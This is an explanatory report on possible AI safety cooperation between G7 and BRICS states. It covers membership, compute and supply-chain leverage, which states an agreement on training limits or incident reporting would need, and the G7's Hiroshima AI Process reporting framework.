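# International cooperation on AI between the G7 and BRICS states

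## The two groups and what they could cooperate on

The G7 and BRICS are informal groups of states whose leaders meet once a year. The G7 members are the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, all rich democracies. The European Union also takes part. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Most counts also include Saudi Arabia, which brings the total to eleven. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, so the two leading AI powers belong to different groups. BRICS also includes many of the governments that want more say over AI, which they largely import.

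AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Any cooperation on it between the G7 and BRICS would be among their member states, because neither group has the legal standing to sign an agreement.

### Who belongs, and how each group decides

The G7 grew out of the first oil crisis. Six governments met at Rambouillet in 1975 on France's initiative, and Canada joined them the next year. Russia entered in 1998, and the others excluded it in 2014, when it invaded Crimea. Russia has therefore belonged to both groups. The French Foreign Ministry, in *France's action in the G7* (2026), describes a forum with "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The government that holds the yearly chair therefore hosts the summit, organises the ministerial meetings, pays for the work and chooses the outside guests.

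A joint G7 text needs every member's agreement, which has recently been hard to get. The Evian summit in June 2026 was the second in a row to end without a joint communiqué, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took as a sign of deepening divisions over policy. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), one of the French president's two apparent goals was a constructive conversation between President Trump and the other six leaders on a limited number of issues. Leaders who cannot agree on a communiqué can still issue statements on single subjects, as they did in 2025 on the adoption of AI by businesses.

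The EU takes part in the G7 but is not counted among the seven, and CFR calls it a "nonenumerated" member. The French Foreign Ministry dates the European Commission's entry to 1977, while CFR dates full EU participation to 1981. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the EU. It matters more on AI than its status in the G7 suggests, because it is the only participant that makes binding law without being a state. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to follow its AI Act, and many then apply the same rules elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists this influence among the reasons BRICS governments feel that others write the rules for them.

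BRICS has as little formal structure as the G7. It has no founding treaty, budget of its own or permanent secretariat, according to BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*. The chair, which Brazil held in 2025, passes each January in the order of the letters in the group's name. Members decide by consensus, including on who may join. A candidate writes to the chair, the leaders' personal envoys study the request, the foreign ministers make a recommendation, and the leaders decide. Candidates must be on good terms with every existing member, support reform of the United Nations and its Security Council, and refrain from unilateral sanctions. The sanctions condition alone would exclude the G7 governments that have sanctioned Russia.

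Since October 2024, BRICS has also had a lower tier of "partner countries". They are invited to particular sessions of the summit and of the foreign ministers' meetings, and to other meetings if the chair proposes it and the members agree. They may endorse the final declarations, including any text on AI, but cannot block them, because only members take part in the consensus. Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Uzbekistan had accepted partner status by January 2025, and Anantam IAS's *BRICS Host Country*, a guide for Indian civil-service candidates, lists Vietnam as a tenth.

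Saudi Arabia's BRICS membership is unclear, apparently by choice. BRICS leaders invited it to join in 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it neither accepted nor declined, but Russia announced it as a member on 1 January 2024, and official mentions of membership then disappeared from Saudi media. In May 2025, two people with direct knowledge of Saudi policy told Reuters (2025) that the kingdom had still not joined. One of them and a diplomat said Riyadh did not want to anger Washington during negotiations. DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* (2026) still described the kingdom's status as "somewhat ambiguous" in September 2026. That same week, the Saudi foreign minister flew to the New Delhi summit to represent the crown prince, according to Jambi's *How Saudi Arabia benefited from engaging with BRICS at India summit* (2026). A BRICS text on AI is therefore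 not sufficient evidence of Saudi policy.

Growth has made consensus harder for BRICS, as Mihaela Papa, who directs the BRICS Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told DW before the New Delhi summit. The members now include Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which are on opposing sides of a war (Reuters, *India hosts BRICS summit as Iran war tests bloc unity*, 2026). Yet the leaders agreed on a joint declaration, which Singh, Acharya and Sharma called a significant diplomatic breakthrough in *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions* (2026). The much smaller G7 produced no common text that year. But a declaration that both Tehran and Abu Dhabi can accept probably requires little of either, so it doesn't show that BRICS is the more united group.

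### Size, and the limits of both groups

BRICS has about five times the population of the G7. BRICS accounts for 49.5% of the world's people, according to BRICS Brasil, and the G7 for 9.8%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

Which group has the larger output depends on how one converts currencies. At purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which a sum of money buys the same volume of goods in both countries, the G7 produced 28.3% of world output in 2025, according to the IMF. The country shares in *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), a working paper of the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, add up to 39.8% for BRICS, including Saudi Arabia but not the United Arab Emirates or Ethiopia. At market exchange rates, the G7 is larger. Chaturvedi (2025), in *Datanomics*, put its share of world output at 45% in 2025. Jiang's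 total for BRICS, $29.2 trillion out of $105.4 trillion on somewhat older data, comes to 28%, although Jiang rounds it up to a third. The market-rate figures are arguably more relevant to AI, since advanced chips sell at world prices and are no cheaper in countries with low living costs.

One member also accounts for about half of each total. The United States contributes 14.6 of the G7's 28.3 percentage points, and China contributes 19.6 of the roughly 40 for BRICS.

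Neither group can pass laws, fine members or send inspectors. If a government signs a summit text and ignores it, the others can complain. But the groups can start work that other bodies continue. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Both now have far wider memberships than the G7. A summit text on AI would similarly gain force if national legislatures or a standing organisation took it up.

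The chair's control of the agenda will matter more than usual in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 and China takes over BRICS (NDTV, 2026). These two states have the most at stake in frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability. A G7 chair can also bring members of the two groups together, since it may invite whom it likes. According to Behram's *The Company They Keep* (2026), Canada's guests in 2025 included Brazil, India, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and France invited the Emirates again in 2026.

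### Why a state acting alone holds back too little

An AI model trained in one country can cause harm in others. Someone in a second country could use it over the internet, or download it if the company publishes it, and write malicious software that harms a person in a third country, whose government had no say in how the company tested the model. An accident with a poorly controlled system could cross borders the same way. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) adds slower cross-border harms, such as market power concentrating in a few companies and countries while jobs disappear in others.

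The government of the country where the developer is based is best placed to prevent such harm, and it bears most of the burden of doing so. Suppose that each of two states can impose a safety rule on its own AI companies. A state that imposes the rule loses 3 units through delay and lost sales, and the rule spares each of the two states 2 units of harm. If one state acts alone, it ends up 1 unit worse off, while the other gains 2. If both act, each loses 3 units but avoids 4 units of harm, so each ends up 1 unit better off. Both states therefore prefer acting together to not acting at all, but each would do better still if only the other acted, so neither acts without some assurance.

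The argument depends on these numbers and fails with others. If the rule spared the state that imposed it 4 units of harm, that state would impose it whatever its neighbour did. This is why governments regulate AI at home without waiting for others. The argument shows only that they will tend to regulate less than they would collectively want.

Rivalry makes caution harder to accept, because a state loses more by delaying if a competitor uses the time to pull ahead. Roberts and colleagues trace the problem to the absence of any authority above states, which leaves each unsure what the others intend and whether anyone will enforce a deal. The problem is worse for AI than for most subjects because the same technical advance can have both economic and military uses. They do not think that national competition rules out cooperation. In their account, much of the damage to trust comes from the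 belief that AI decides who wins, and from talk of an "arms race", which some industry figures have used to argue for more funding and less regulation at home. They add that even willing states would have to deal with a crowd of international bodies that have overlapping mandates, work slowly and include more participants than their founders planned for.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on AI in four rather different ways, and the example of the two states fits only some of them.

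The easiest form of cooperation is sharing information, such as test results, accident reports and methods for finding dangerous abilities in a model. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 partly to advance knowledge of advanced AI worldwide. A government that shares a testing method gives up little, even if no other government shares anything in return. It gives up more when the information describes a weakness, because a rival may exploit it instead of fixing it.

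Common standards are agreed ways of building, testing or describing a system. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have published several for AI. Standards are partly self-enforcing, because a company that departs from a widely used one finds it harder to sell abroad. Their coverage is a weakness, however. Roberts and colleagues observe that these standards bodies exist mainly to make rules consistent so that companies can grow, and that companies have the least to gain from strict protections.

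Mutual restraint means that each side refrains from something, such as building a certain kind of system, on condition that the other does too. States have discussed rules for lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. As in the two-state example, a state that keeps its word while the other cheats may lose a military or commercial lead. Restraint therefore depends more than any other kind of cooperation on verification, which is how each side checks on the other.

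The last kind of cooperation is sharing access and benefits, which covers chips, models, training and the gains from AI. BRICS leaders put this at the centre of their 2025 declaration on AI governance. D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian chair's website, summarised its principle as a right of all countries, whatever their stage of development, to benefit from, develop and use AI. The burden of sharing falls on the states that have the technology, and the gains go mostly to those that lack it. Access is therefore a natural thing to trade, because a government with no frontier model has little to restrain but can ask for access in return for its support.

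### Declarations, commitments and treaties

The legal form of an agreement is separate from its subject. In a declaration, governments state a shared view. Declarations are quick to negotiate and can attract many signatures. TV BRICS reported that 91 countries and international organisations signed the one from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Declarations with broad support are usually less precise. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, for example, but Roberts and colleagues found that the EU interpreted this as involving a ban on facial recognition, while China, citing social stability, permitted facial recognition systems that identify ethnicity.

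A voluntary commitment is a promise to do a particular thing. No court or authority can enforce it, but outsiders can see whether the state or company kept it. One example is the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023. Companies choose whether to apply the code, and in 2024 the G7 adopted a mechanism to certify those that do. Non-binding texts have a poor record when nobody follows up. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice, and the rest faced no consequences.

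A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Ratification usually requires a parliament to approve the treaty and domestic law to change to match. There may be no court to hear a complaint, and states can often withdraw, but a government that breaks a treaty breaks the law, and its own judges and officials may hold it to the text. Treaties also take time. Roberts and colleagues saw promise in the convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, but warned that its conventions have historically been slow to be ratified. They also noted that states with no part in drafting such conventions have refused to join and pressed for a UN process instead. BRICS states would probably respond the same way to a treaty that G7 governments wrote among themselves.

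These forms can turn into one another. A voluntary technical standard becomes compulsory once a law refers to it, and the EU has relied on standards bodies in this way to fill in parts of its AI Act.

### AI in late 2026

By late 2026 the most capable AI models carry out long software and research tasks with little supervision, and their ability to find flaws in computer networks can help intruders as well as the networks' owners. Governments have moved AI up their agendas. Malay Mail (2026) listed the rise of AI among the topics for the G7 summit in Evian, alongside the wars in Ukraine and Iran. NDTV reported that BRICS ministers committed their governments the same year to carrying out their joint statement on AI governance. The issue is urgent partly because new models arrive within months, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify.

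## Deciding which states an agreement needs

An agreement on AI safety needs only the states whose absence would defeat its purpose, not every member of the G7 and BRICS. Which states those are depends on the purpose and on who holds the resources needed for AI.

### The resources that give a state influence

The most obvious resource is a frontier developer, a company that trains frontier models. Frontier developers need compute, which comes from specialised chips. Very few factories can make these chips, and the factories rely on a few suppliers for machines and materials. Capital and energy determine how many chips a country can buy and run. Researchers and engineers are another resource, and they can move abroad more easily than factories can. A government without any of these can still have influence through the size of its market and through regulatory reach. For example, companies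 follow some EU rules outside the EU too.

It isn't always clear which state holds a resource. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. For each element, they record separately where the supplying firm has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while four have production or operations in Vietnam. They add that neither the location of a firm's headquarters nor that of the work is enough to show that a government has control. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the British and American governments both have some power over it.

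### The United States and China

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by an American research group, puts 72% of the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of data from Epoch AI and the US central bank, puts the US share at 75%, China's at 15%, the EU's at less than 5% and everyone else's at 5%.

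The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds, because they cover only systems that researchers could verify and because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But even if China had twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates from customs data, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

The gap in computing power between the largest single sites is even wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a November report for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power each building at Horinger could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger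 has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times the central estimate and eight times the top of the range. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

China's main constraint is chips. Epoch AI estimates that, partly because of American export controls, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Energy is less of a problem. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, describes a new campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, about seven times the power that Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger's four AI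 buildings. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in the same region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

American companies also spend far more. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, but Epoch AI puts AI capital spending alone at close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also estimates that these four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's yearly AI index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States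 and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison understates China's investment because it leaves out state money.

The United States leads China by much less in models than in compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points on a public leaderboard, according to *US vs China*. China also leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. China therefore matters more to an agreement than its tenth of the world's compute suggests. In a chart the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's data, the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

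### The other G7 members and the EU

The United Kingdom's main asset is its ability to test models. Its AI Security Institute examines leading American models for dangerous abilities, which few other governments can do. An agreement that based its limits on what a model can do, rather than how much compute was used to train it, would need that skill.

Japan makes materials and equipment for chip factories. Liu and Turobov find Japanese firms across a broad range of supply chain layers, but with few elements in each, and Japanese policy documents focus on equipment.

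France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere develop AI models. Their chief executives attended the Evian summit in June 2026, as did the heads of Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia, according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). These companies are small by American standards. Stanford HAI counts one notable model each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom in 2025, and none for the rest of Europe. The count depends on what Epoch AI's staff consider notable, but a more generous definition would hardly close a gap of 50 to one with the United States. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* seems optimistic in describing the country as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world".

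Germany, Japan and France used to lead in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI finds that they now play marginal roles in AI clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% of the world's compute in 2031. The EU's influence comes from its market and its laws. Jiang calls this the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, and gives the EU's data protection law as an earlier example. The effect depends on companies finding it cheaper to obey than to leave. A developer that thought a rule too costly could keep its newest model out of Europe, and Europeans would then have no access to the model and no say over it.

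### The other BRICS members

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bring capital and energy. The Emirates published a national AI strategy in 2017, the same year as China, and according to Jiang it aims to make the country a leader in AI investment. Both Gulf states could host data centres for foreign companies, which might use them to avoid other countries' rules. Both are also exposed to the war in Iran. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

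India has many engineers and users. According to Jiang, it has a strong software industry and low labour costs but weak high-end manufacturing. Its public computing programme is growing from 38,000 to 58,000 chips. Even if those chips were on average as powerful as an H100, the whole programme would have less compute than Horinger. Indian policy documents name eight talent-related elements of the supply chain, but Liu and Turobov point out that this is more evidence of what the government wants than of what Indian firms supply.

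The remaining members have little direct influence over frontier models:

| State | What it brings | Main national AI plans, as Jiang lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Minerals, farming and a large market | 2021, updated 2024 |
| Russia | Energy and raw materials | 2019 |
| South Africa | Minerals and a voice in African forums | 2024 framework, 2026 draft policy |
| Indonesia | A very large number of potential users | 2020, roadmap 2025 |
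| Egypt | A large market and a voice in Arab and African forums | 2021, updated 2025 |
| Ethiopia | A large, young population | 2024 |
| Iran | Energy, and the ability to disrupt Gulf shipping | 2024 |

Jiang finds weaknesses even in the larger economies, such as too little high-technology research in Brazil and uncompetitive industrial products in Russia. Liu and Turobov profile 47 countries and territories but leave out Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran. In South America, Africa, South-East Asia and the Gulf, they often find local firms in only one or two layers of the supply chain.

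These states matter mainly because many of the people AI could help or harm live in them, and because any one of them can hold up a BRICS text.

### Chokepoints outside both groups

Three of the most important suppliers are members of neither group. The most important is Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC began production in the United States in 2025, but Stanford HAI still considers the world's supply dependent on Taiwan. Demand for AI hardware has also made Taiwan a larger supplier of goods to the United States than mainland China, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026).

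The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest patterns on chips. South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The supply of memory can limit chip output as much as the supply of processors. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. South Korea also produced five notable models in 2025, more than Canada, France and the United Kingdom combined. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* links the AI boom to a rise in exports in the first two months of 2026, when South Korea's were 105% higher than a year earlier and Taiwan's were 62% higher.

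The Netherlands could take part in an agreement through the EU, and South Korea could take part as a guest, as it did at Evian. Taiwan is harder to include, because China claims it and would not sign an agreement that Taiwan's government also signed. An agreement would probably have to reach TSMC through the American companies that design most of the AI chips it makes and the governments that control the equipment it needs.

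### Removing one state at a time

An agreement needs a particular state if it would not work without that state, even if every other state joined.

An agreement might, for example, ban training runs on more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half the capacity of Colossus 2. Stanford HAI puts the world's total capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's national shares, and MUFG's upper limit for the EU, to that total gives a rough idea of what each state could do if it stayed out of the agreement.

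| State outside the agreement | Its compute, in H100-equivalents | Runs at the limit it could do at once |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.3 million | 24 |
| China | 1.7 million | 3 |
| EU | under 0.9 million | 1 at most |
| India (public programme only) | about 58,000, if its chips average one H100 | 0 |

The estimates come from different datasets, and most of this compute is used for other work, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. They still show that the agreement fails without the United States, which could do many banned runs at once.

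China is a harder case. It has enough chips in total for three runs, but they are spread over many sites, and the Horinger site has only about a sixth of the compute needed for one. Chinese companies would have to link several sites or build a much larger one. The size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a site of Horinger's size would have enough compute for one run in about 18 months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects slower growth there, to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. At that slower pace, the site would need about four years. An agreement without China could therefore delay larger training runs for a while.

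It would probably fail politically long before then. As in the earlier example of two states, each side accepts restraint only if the other does too. The United States would have a strong reason to leave as soon as China approached the limit, and probably no reason to join at all, because it would be holding back its own companies while its one serious rival caught up. The agreement therefore needs China as well.

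No other state could break the agreement by itself today, except possibly the EU's members acting together. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, including some of what is in Europe, so the EU's absence would do little damage if the limit applied to companies wherever they operated. If it applied only on the territory of the states that had signed, an American company could move a large run to any country that hadn't.

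The Gulf states could become necessary to an agreement because they have the money and energy to host large training runs, though they still need chips. An agreement could include them, or it could control the supply of chips to states that stay out. The second option makes Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan important, because they help determine how quickly a state outside the agreement could add compute.

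Which states an agreement needs also depends on where it sets the limit on training runs. At 50,000 H100-equivalents, India's public programme might be large enough for a banned run, and so might many private data centres around the world. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, governments would have to lower the limit to keep the same protection, and more states would have to agree to it.

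Incident reporting gives a very different result. Suppose the members promise to tell one another about serious accidents and misuse, and each government reports only incidents involving models from its own developers. If 100 incidents happen in a year, in proportion to each country's share of the notable models Stanford HAI lists for 2025, about 56 involve American models, 34 involve Chinese ones and 10 involve models from elsewhere. The other members would still learn of about 44 incidents without the United States, 66 without China and 99 without France.

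Fewer reports are lost without the United States if the country where the harm occurs also reports. If half the incidents with American models happen in other member states, the number still reported rises from 44 to 72. The one-half share is hypothetical, but some incidents would still be reported whatever the share. Since sharing is usually a small burden on a government, the remaining members have no reason to stop. Reporting can therefore start with whichever states are willing.

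The reports would be worse without the United States and China, though. A hospital or bank in Brazil may notice that a model has failed, but the developer has the records that explain why. Only the developer, and perhaps its government, would know about accidents inside a laboratory before a model's release. American and Chinese participation in reporting would be very valuable but not essential. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia hardly matter to a limit on training, but they matter much more to reporting because so many people could use AI there.

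### Power to block and power to set rules

A state can block an agreement if the agreement would fail without that state, or if the state can cut off something the others need. A state can set rules if others adopt what it proposes. These powers often belong to different states.

Taiwan can stop the supply of advanced chips, but has almost no say in international rules. China has an advantage further up the supply chain. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) states that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China. China is dependent too, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Either country could hurt the other by cutting off supplies, which gives both a reason to be careful but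 doesn't help them agree on how to test an AI model.

The EU has little compute and few models, but unlike Taiwan it has wide regulatory reach. The United States has both kinds of power, because its companies' practices tend to spread to everyone else and most agreements would fail without it.

States can also shape rules by hosting the discussion. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studied 327 official documents from the African Union, the G20, APEC (Asia-Pacific economies) and ASEAN (South-East Asian states). It argues that power over governance comes more from convening discussions than from monopolising the technology. ASEAN, for instance, works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. The documents show that such forums can produce common priorities, but they are weaker evidence that the forums have power,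 because a forum can agree on a text that no frontier developer has to follow. A host has most influence when the powerful states want an agreement but none will accept another's draft.

Governments may also overlook leverage they already have. Across 117 policy documents, Liu and Turobov found that about a third of the references to specific parts of the supply chain concern just four: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data are held, and national datasets. A third of the 137 parts never appear in the documents. A government that doesn't know its firms supply a scarce material is unlikely to ask for anything in return for it.

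### Could middle powers gain weight by pooling resources?

Canada's government published an AI strategy on 4 June 2026 that includes more than C$2 billion (US$1.4 billion) of spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The government admits that Canada relies on foreign providers for much of its compute and that almost all the factories making its AI chips are abroad. Part of its plan for reducing this dependence is a multilateral alliance that would let Canada move "from reliance to resilience". Canada already has eleven recent partnerships that include AI, and a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany that it wants to extend to other countries in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf.

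The case for the plan grew stronger within days, when an American order led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models worldwide. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to the Associated Press. Companies are also starting to combine. Cohere bought the German developer Aleph Alpha earlier in 2026, and its chief executive wants to extend its partnerships to every G7 country.

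Whether pooling would work depends on what the members want from it, and it looks like a weak way to compete in frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that all the states outside the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute between them, and American companies own part of that. Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% and the rest of the world 11%, against 15% for China. So even if all these countries pooled their compute, which won't happen, they would have only about as much as China. Canada's budget is also small for the task. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than four times Canada's planned spending, and it has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

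Pooling makes more sense for securing access and influencing rules. Several governments could share a testing programme that none could afford alone, or jointly buy computing time from more than one supplier. They could also require developers to provide the same safety information before selling in any of their markets, which would be harder to ignore than a request from Canada alone.

In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Branka Marijan supports an alliance of like-minded countries but argues that the Canadian government has not worked out how to put it into practice. She wants shared computing infrastructure, joint research, common standards, and a decision about which international forums Canada intends to lead. She also sees a risk that countries pursuing sovereignty will build incompatible systems, which would be a particular problem for military allies. She thinks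 the alliance won't be enough if Canada wants to contribute to global governance, because Canada must also deal with states whose values differ sharply from its own.

Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have the most leverage as a group, because together they supply things that American and Chinese developers need and cannot quickly replace. If they acted together, they could ask for a role in setting safety rules in return for reliable supplies. But all four have close security ties to the United States, and their companies would lose sales in any dispute. Washington could also offer one of them a better, separate deal, and the group would lose much of its bargaining power if Taiwan or the Netherlands left.

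## What the G7 has agreed, and where its members differ

The G7's main agreement on AI safety is the Hiroshima AI Process. It consists of rules for organisations that develop advanced AI and a system for reporting how they apply those rules. Every G7 government supports the process, but organisations do not have to follow the rules or report. The members disagree about who should control access to frontier models. This became an open dispute in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of them.

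### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and in October they published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct. The principles are general aims, such as being open about how a system works and finding its weaknesses. They build on earlier principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The code lists 11 actions for developers. These include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

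Maremonti (2024), in *The G7 and AI Governance*, described the code as a temporary measure that might lead to more binding rules. The G7 has not made it binding since. EU officials have said that the drafters of the AI Act drew on the process, so some of the code's content may have reached binding law indirectly.

The G7 has no permanent staff to check whether anyone follows the code, so in March 2024 its digital ministers asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring it. That summer the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version in February 2025. The G7 also gathered outside support through a Friends Group of governments that endorse the principles. By January 2026 the group had 57 countries and one region.

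### What organisations report

Each participating organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections. The questions cover how it finds and tests for risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, and what it publishes about a system's abilities and limits. They also cover who is responsible for these matters internally, how the organisation labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and what it does to spread the benefits of AI. It can answer at any length, about a single model or the whole company, and can mark a question as not applicable. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

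By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports.

| Country the OECD lists | First round | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Other BRICS members | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 4 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported in both rounds, so the process covers most of the leading American developers, though Meta has not reported. Many of the other reports come from organisations with little bearing on frontier safety, including a preparatory school in South Korea that has filed twice.

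The French reports all followed the launch of a revised questionnaire in Paris in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November, but Mistral and Amazon had not.

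The OECD (2025) assessed the first reports fairly favourably. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely and that organisations often said EU legislation had shaped their approach.

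Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models, so the reports were rarely comparable. Organisations described their safety tests but seldom gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller organisations, pointing readers to their published policies instead. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the questionnaire completed it.

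The reports are therefore decent evidence of what companies are willing to say in public, but much weaker evidence of what they do. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to state which parts an independent auditor has checked, and to answer a mix of fixed and open questions so that the reports are easier to compare. Companies may resist because comparison could expose gaps in their practices. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations heard objections to a proposal for scoring the reports.

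### How some BRICS members take part

An organisation can report only if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. France and Canada started the Global Partnership, and the OECD now hosts it. India and Brazil are not OECD members, but their companies are eligible because both countries belong to the Global Partnership. The Indian technology company Infosys has reported twice, but no Brazilian organisation has reported. Infosys hosted an event on the framework in New Delhi in February 2026 with Japan's communications ministry and the OECD, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

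The Global Partnership also works with governments that have not joined. Its plans include a set of policy tools that the OECD is developing with countries outside the partnership, and a contribution to India's AI summit.

The United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, both BRICS members, joined the Friends Group, but their companies cannot report. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries in this position. Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam are also among them, and all four are BRICS partner countries, so nearly half of the excluded countries are members or partners of BRICS. Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting organisations from every country in the Friends Group. The G7 would give up very little by doing so, because the OECD does not vouch for any of the reports. The largest gap would remain, however, because no Chinese developer has reported.

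### From Kananaskis to Evian

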